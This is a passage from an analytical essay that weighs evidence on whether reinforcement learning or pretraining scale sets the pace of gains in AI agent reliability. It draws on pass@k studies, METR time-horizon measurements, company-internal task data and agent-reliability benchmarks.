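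The rare moves were still common enough for RL to find easily. A move with a 4% chance turns up in about 28% of groups of eight attempts. A model would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 15,600 attempts, but RL could still learn each move from easier puzzles.

Shen and colleagues also tested a simple version of sharpening, in which RL raises every move's probability to the same power and rescales the results, making likely moves more likely in every position. After 750 steps, the best-fitting power was 1.35, but applying it removed only 17% of the difference between the probabilities before and after RL. RL changed the probabilities much more in some positions than in others. This rules out uniform sharpening, but not sharpening in the broader sense used here, since a model that gives a correct move a 4% chance can already produce it.

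RL lowers reliability when it strengthens a wrong move. More pretraining might prevent this, but so might RL methods that avoid reinforcing wrong moves, which Shen and colleagues suggest. They also found that RL made the models consider more candidate moves but did not make them look further ahead, and lines of more than five moves remained difficult. If the same is true of language models, RL might improve individual decisions well before it improves long plans.

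### RL on barely pretrained models

The pace claim would be more plausible if RL did little until a model had been pretrained for a long time. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this with a 1-billion-parameter language model whose full pretraining run had 50 billion tokens. At different points in the run, they trained one copy of the model with RL directly, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with fine-tuning followed by RL. They continued training each copy until it stopped improving.

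After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of the usual 20 tokens per parameter, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from about 2% to about 18%. Pass@32 also rose substantially. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL did about as well as fine-tuning followed by RL, although the model trained with direct RL had seen no worked solutions after pretraining.

However, RL was unpredictable on models pretrained on fewer than 10 billion tokens. Some runs failed only because of their random seed, and the reported scores come from runs that succeeded. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful one, but the score on separate problems never passed the 10% that the model could earn for correct formatting. More pretraining therefore made RL more dependable and raised the final score.

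#### Whether RL widened coverage

In these experiments, direct RL raised both pass@1 and coverage (pass@32). When the model was fine-tuned first, fine-tuning raised pass@32 by a large amount, and RL then lowered it slightly while still raising pass@1. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing of coverage others have blamed on RL results largely from fine-tuning beforehand. They suggest that a fine-tuned model has already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL mostly refines what it knows.

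This explanation doesn't fit all the earlier evidence. The main maths models that Yue and colleagues studied had not gone through supervised fine-tuning, yet their coverage still fell behind their base models' when both were given many attempts. The two results may be compatible because the studies used different numbers of attempts. Base models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, so they might have found the same crossover with 1,000.

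Part of the gain may also come from learning the answer format. The pretrained models needed eight worked examples in the prompt because they couldn't reliably follow instructions. The models trained with reinforcement learning were given no examples, but they had earned rewards for correct formatting. A model that can solve a problem but often fails to present an answer would improve at every k once it learned the format.

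Other changes after pretraining also widened coverage. The training set had an average of 23 solutions per problem, and fine-tuning on all of them produced a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL did. Another method averaged an RL update and a fine-tuning update at every step. It had the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower. Reliability depends on pass@1, so this would help only as a stage before further training.

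Sampling more attempts per question, by contrast, made little difference to the final score after RL. Bansal and colleagues found that 5 attempts per question led to scores similar to those from 64, and used less compute. This was true even on questions that the model solved at most 8 times in 64. If RL could learn only from successes on the same question, 64 attempts should have had a clear advantage on these hard questions. The model may also have learned from some questions how to answer others, so that it relied less on finding a correct answer to each one by chance.

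### Which pretraining data the model sees

Direct RL worked less well on MATH, which has harder problems. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies and measured how much RL improved each new model.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute, relative to the original (calculated) | Gain from RL on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 billion parameters | 50 billion | 1 | Small |
| Larger, 4 billion parameters | 50 billion | 4 | No larger than the original's |
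| Original size, with extra maths data | 60 billion | 1.2 | Much larger |

Using 20% more compute to train on relevant data increased the gain from RL more than using four times the compute to train a larger model. Pretraining clearly affected the gain from RL, but its scale poorly predicted the size of that gain. This fits the Coverage Principle, the theory that RL's success depends on whether pretraining has made good responses likely enough for RL to find, not on average pretraining loss.

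The comparison supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. The larger model both started and ended with a higher score than the original, and users care about the final score, not the gain. The extra data also included worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so adding them resembled fine-tuning for the test. Developers can't always find data that close to the work they want a model to do.

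A defender of the pace claim could reasonably count data quality as part of better pretraining, but this changes the claim. If 10 billion well-chosen tokens can do more for RL than a fourfold increase in compute, the pace depends on how quickly developers find or write good data, and that may improve much faster or more slowly than pretraining runs grow. The experiment also does not refute the claim outright, because it did not show a failure rate orders of magnitude lower at the same pretraining compute.

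#### Tasks at the edge of what a model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled each stage of training separately and found that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were difficult for the model but still within its reach.

Both conditions follow from how RL works. If the model already solves 99% of the tasks within 128 attempts, RL can raise pass@128 by at most one percentage point. If the model almost never solves them, RL has few successes to reinforce.

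This may explain some of the disagreement about whether RL widens coverage. Experiments on problems the base model has nearly mastered would mostly show sharpening, while experiments on problems just beyond its usual range could show new successes. Besides changing pretraining, developers can also choose RL problems that match what the model can currently do and replace them as it improves.

Zhang and colleagues also studied how models transfer what they know to unfamiliar contexts. In their experiments, RL could not make up for pretraining that left out the rarer contexts entirely, but a small amount of exposure was enough. If the same is true of larger models, pretraining data must include rare kinds of task, but they need not make up much of it.

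They then added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems that differed from the training data. More RL or simply a larger pretraining run was therefore not the best use of compute. Mid-training could be classified as late pretraining, but its benefit came from what the model trained on before RL, not from a larger compute budget.

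#### When RL favours one kind of answer

*Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, pretrained on different mixtures of general mathematics text and question-and-answer datasets. RL strengthened one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others. This can raise or lower coverage, as in the strategy-selection model by Cheng and colleagues.

Two models of the same size could therefore respond differently to the same RL because they learned different ways of answering in pretraining. RL on GSM8K also improved performance on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on AIME competition problems, so the ways of answering it strengthened were useful beyond GSM8K.

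The paper also points out a weakness in research on public models. Their developers often release the weights but not the pretraining data, so outsiders can't tell whether a base model succeeds at large k because of general ability or because it was trained on similar questions. Many of the comparisons between base and RL-trained models used Qwen and Llama models, so this doubt applies to them.

### Forecasting RL results from pass@k

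If coverage limits what RL can do, a base model's pass@k should help predict how well it performs after RL. The evidence mostly supports this. Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. But most of those models were successive checkpoints from the same pretraining runs. Nearly everything about them improved as pretraining continued, so the number of pretraining tokens might have predicted the results just as well.

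*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) provides a better test, because it compares pass@64 with pass@1 as predictors of scores after RL. The researchers took models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, fit a line between scores before and after RL for some of them, and used it to predict the scores of the rest after RL. For models with the most fine-tuning, 5 to 20 billion tokens, predictions from pass@64 had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual results, compared with 0.70 for predictions from pass@1.

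If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.94 would let a developer pick the better of two models about 89% of the time, compared with 75% for a correlation of 0.70. That would be useful when choosing a starting model for an expensive RL run. However, these base models had all been fine-tuned, so the result does not show that pass@64 measured straight after pretraining would work as well.

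Milletarì and Kundu appear to disagree. They write that pass@k describes sampling from the current model and "neither predicts nor bounds" what that model can achieve after training. They offer this as a remark and do not prove or test it.

Their own data seem to fit the ceiling claim better. They compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL on 507 business tasks, such as booking and banking support. RL raised pass@1 by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of work. The change in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 barely changed. The starting model's pass@20 was therefore roughly an upper limit on single-attempt success after this run.

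The disagreement is mostly about what "predict" means. Pass@64 can be a good guide to which of several similar models will score highest after the same RL, but it can't determine the final score on its own, because the score also depends on the training. In the curriculum experiment by Cai and colleagues, the same Qwen2.5-7B model had much wider coverage after the curriculum than after plain RL.

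Milletarì and Kundu are right that pass@k before RL is not a bound on accuracy after RL. One of Qu's small models failed every test problem in 64 attempts before RL and solved nearly half of them in a single attempt afterwards. A larger k makes such cases less common, but it also makes pass@k less useful for predicting the limit of RL, because the predicted limit approaches 100% on any solvable task as k grows.

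## The record of frontier systems

Outsiders can measure how quickly commercial models have become more reliable and compare that with what they know about how developers trained them. But they can't vary the pretraining themselves, and each release may change the pretraining, the RL and the surrounding software at once.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the time a person needs. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. A four-hour horizon refers to tasks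 that take a person four hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from METR's older set of tasks. In the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, one participant pointed out that the 80% horizon had stayed between 27 and 32 minutes since OpenAI's previous leading model, while the 50% horizon had jumped. Another thought Opus 4.5 had become better at long tasks and slightly worse at short ones. So for a few months, the best models could sometimes finish much longer tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones.

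The 80% horizon has risen since. METR estimated it at 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as 4 hours. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, but warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account gives the horizon's doubling time as 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and presumably refer to a 50% success rate.

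### From horizons to nines

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to convert one horizon into another. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted by how long a person would take. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

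S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 80% horizon should therefore be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1.4% of it. The table compares these predictions with the measurements. Its last column instead uses the type of curve METR fits, drawn through each model's two measured horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, measured | 99% horizon, half-life model | 99% horizon, METR's type of curve |
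|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 4 min | 7 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h (at least) | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 14 min | 4 min |

Under the half-life model, adding a nine of reliability at a fixed task length requires a horizon about ten times longer. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail 4.2% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 160-hour horizon would fail 0.43%. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, each nine takes about 13 months. It would take 12 months if the doubling time were 3.6 months, and 23 if it were seven months, METR's older estimate.

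At that rate, each additional nine of reliability would come quickly and at regular intervals. But the calculation assumes that the trend at 50% success also holds at 99%, where nobody has measured it.

### Why the forecast is fragile

The half-life prediction, which assumes a constant failure rate, is that a model's 80% horizon will be 32% of its 50% horizon. The measured ratio is 9% for Opus 4.5 and at most 19% for Mythos Preview, or 25% with Naam's figure. Both models therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply.

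METR's type of curve allows for this. It has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where a smaller β means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.84 for Mythos Preview. With those values, each nine takes a horizon 51 or 15 times longer, instead of ten. At four months per doubling, that is 23 or 16 months per nine. The choice of curve matters even more for the 99% horizon, which for Opus 4.5 is either four minutes or seven seconds.

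#### Tasks that a model always fails

A model may also lack a skill that some tasks need, whatever their length. Suppose it fails 15% of tasks at every length and has a constant failure rate per unit of task length on the rest. Its 80% horizon is 11% of its 50% horizon, close to the 9% measured for Opus 4.5. But it has no 99% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 85%, and a longer half-life on the other tasks would not raise it to even one nine (90%).

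GPT-5's results suggest that real models have both kinds of failure. METR found that, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5 therefore solved about two-thirds of these tasks at least once in six runs. If it had solved those tasks every time, its single-attempt success rate would have risen from around 50% to around 67%, still far below 90%. The other third seem to be outside the model's coverage, but six failures on a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%.

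Repeated attempts are probably not independent either. Khanal and colleagues found systematic departures from independence when they tested open models. They also looked for what they call meltdowns, where an agent starts using its tools in a disorganised way, such as repeating calls or contradicting what it has read. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to these models' more ambitious plans. An agent in that state is much more likely to fail in the next minute than one working normally, so its failure rate isn't constant.

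#### Noise in the measurements

Even the 50% horizons are uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of where its limit was. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and this alone lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

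METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. That is a reasonable guess over several years, but the 50% and 80% trends can differ for months at a time, as they did in late 2025, when the 80% horizon stayed flat.

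### Success on a company's own work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and come with automatic checks, which makes them well suited to RL. Results from inside companies are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's researchers' tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
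| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Under the half-life model, either row implies that the horizon grew about 1.9-fold in seven months, a doubling time of roughly seven and a half months. At that rate, each additional nine of reliability would take about two years. The researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An average across such different tasks is little help in judging whether a company can leave any one of them to an agent.

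Naam used the data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. It is about a tenth of the two to three hours at which OpenAI's agents succeeded roughly half the time, so here too the 80% horizon is much shorter than the half-life model predicts. Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. His comparison does show that a horizon measured on clean tasks can't be applied directly to a company's work. But part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it, and an expert who knows the project may be much faster.

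METR's November update also included work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is hard to apply to such work because no program can check the result.

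### Did pretraining scale drive the gains?

GPT-5 is the clearest known case against a simple version of the pace claim. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, a very large model released about six months earlier that didn't write out long reasoning before answering. Because pretraining is part of training, GPT-5's pretraining probably also used less compute than all of GPT-4.5's training.

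Meanwhile, reliability on METR's tasks improved quickly. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a rise in the best 50% horizon from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August. It says the year's gains on maths and science benchmarks came "largely without the need for larger training runs" and credits new RL-trained reasoning models with continuing the advance.

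This should not have happened if pretraining compute alone set the pace. But the case doesn't show that RL replaced pretraining, because OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it spent on RL for GPT-5. Better pretraining data could have given a smaller run wider coverage, as extra maths data did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. OpenAI could also have trained GPT-5 on the outputs of larger models. The claim that pretraining sets the pace could survive either explanation, but it would no longer be about the scale of the model's own pretraining.

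#### A temporary boost from RL

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* offers another explanation for the recent speedup in time horizon growth. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Epoch AI's forecast about reasoning models makes a similar argument.

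Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. If that figure is right, the slowdown had not yet appeared on METR's tasks. It may still come, but it would reflect a limit on total compute, not on coverage.

#### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from a METR investigation for which Anthropic provided internal data, including training compute. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's index of benchmark scores about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. With considerable uncertainty, it attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own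 research.

This counts against the idea that the pace of progress simply follows the growth of training runs. But the finding concerns the change in pace, so steady growth in training compute, including pretraining, could still have produced much of the progress already under way. The index also measures capability across benchmarks and doesn't distinguish reaching 99.9% reliability from reaching 90%. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

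Readers can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Developers generally don't publish how much compute they use for pretraining and RL on their leading models, so outsiders can't plot the failure rates of models such as Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra against the scale of their pretraining. The GPT-5 comparison counts against a strict pace claim, but the claim remains untested for the newest closed models.

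### Consistency and model size

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, even though accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on a test of simulated customer service and barely at all on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks.

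They define reliability differently from the success rate of a single attempt. Their overall score averages three things.

- Consistency is whether a model gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds after a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rephrases the request.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.

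The outcome consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, but also if all five fail. If four succeed, it scores only 0.36.

This affects how to read Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that smaller models fail the hard tasks every time. A model that solves the same 40% of tasks every time and never solves the rest has perfect consistency. A model that solves every task 90% of the time scores 0.64 on consistency, although it has one nine of reliability and the first model has about a fifth of a nine.

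The study is therefore good evidence that larger models don't automatically behave more predictably, but weak evidence about whether pretraining scale adds nines of reliability. Models with a reasoning stage were generally more reliable than those without one, which fits the view that RL helps, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still failed when a request was rephrased. Developers could plausibly train against these failures directly by including varied wordings in RL.

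The benchmarks are also too small to measure high reliability. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 customer-service tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Five runs of each task make 130 attempts, fewer than the 300 needed to show a failure rate below 1% even if none fail. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy significantly and improved the models' calibration, since a correct model looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

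### Engineering code that works some of the time

Researchers who have published both pass@k and pass^k for 2026 models have often found a large gap between them. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend or vibrate. Each model made five attempts per task. Claude Opus 5, using software that let it run and revise its code, had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%.

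With five attempts at each of 17 tasks, only one set of results fits both percentages. Opus 5 must have solved 13 tasks every time and the other four in three, two, two and one of the five attempts. That makes 73 successes in 85 attempts, or 86%. It solved every task at least once, so its coverage of this small set was complete, but its success rate was still below 90%, the first nine of reliability.

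These are good conditions for more RL. Opus 5 solved even the hardest task once in five attempts, and at that rate 97% of groups of sixteen rollouts would contain at least one success. This result is for the finished model, not its base model, but in most of the earlier comparisons the base model's coverage was at least as wide at large k. Pretraining doesn't seem to have kept Opus 5 from doing these tasks reliably. But seventeen tasks are too few to show whether it covers 99.9% of such work.

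#### Why the agents submitted wrong code

Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 attempts by several models in which the agent finished its work but submitted incorrect code. In 73.1% of them, the agent's tests didn't cover enough cases. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which incorrect code can pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code.

Writing code and testing it turned out to be fairly separate skills. In trials where models couldn't run anything, the model that was best at writing code succeeded 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of the tests it wrote both accepted correct code and rejected faulty code. For a different model, 82.6% of tests did both.

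Some improvements came from changing the software around a model. When Opus 5 could run and revise its code, its pass@3 rose from 90.6% to 96.5% and its pass^3 from 65.9% to 77.1%. An exploratory setup that gave the coding and the testing to separate agents did best, with a pass@3 of 97.6% and a pass^3 of 88.8%. Those figures imply 6 failures in 85 attempts, compared with 12 for Opus 5 working as a single agent. Halving the failures adds about a third of a nine of reliability, without any further training. But the exploratory setup solved only two more tasks every time, 15 instead of 13, so the improvement needs confirmation on a larger set.

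### Rules that catch known mistakes

In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) tried to make agents more dependable by adding rules to the harness, the software that runs a model and carries out its actions. They searched failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for mistakes that agents made after doing the hard part. In one case, an agent wrote a working server and checked that it responded, but the server shut down when the agent's session ended. When the agent tries to stop, the corresponding rule adds an instruction to restart the server so that it keeps running and then test it again. Most of the rules only add an instruction like this, and a few block destructive commands.

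One study ran three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 twice on each of 87 tasks, with and without rules. The rules had little effect on whether Sol, the strongest version, could solve a task, but a larger effect on whether it solved the task both times.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| At least one success in two attempts | 86.2% | 87.4% |
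| Success in both attempts | 64.4% | 73.6% |

The rules raised the number of tasks that Sol solved twice from 56 to 64, but the number it solved at least once rose by only one. Failures fell from 43 to 34 out of 174 single attempts, a reliability gain of about a tenth of a nine. This rise in single-attempt success could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The rules also increased Sol's total cost by 47.7%, because they were triggered on 81 of the 87 tasks. A narrower set of rules for Terra, the middle version, raised its single-attempt success by 6.3 points and its cost by only 0.9%.

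To test whether the content of the rules mattered, Agarwal and Jain ran a randomised experiment with Terra on 14 tasks that the rules covered. The agent succeeded 61% of the time with the real rules, 39% with no rules, and 36% when the harness interrupted it at the same moments with generic advice to review its work. Success was 39% when the agent was told to verify its solution and 43% when it was told to reconsider it. The planned comparison, between the real rules and the generic interruptions, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061).

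Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that develops the software they used, so they have a financial interest in the result. They also derived the rules from failures on the same benchmark, and an agent doing different work would make mistakes that these rules don't cover. But a company that runs the same kinds of job every day could write rules from its own failures, and might get more from them than the benchmark average suggests.

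Sol still failed both attempts at 11 tasks with the rules, compared with 12 without them. The rules got Terra to follow the right procedure in both attempts at one task, but it failed each time because it couldn't write the required program. Rules can protect a solution that a model has already found, but on tasks like that one, the model must first be able to find one.
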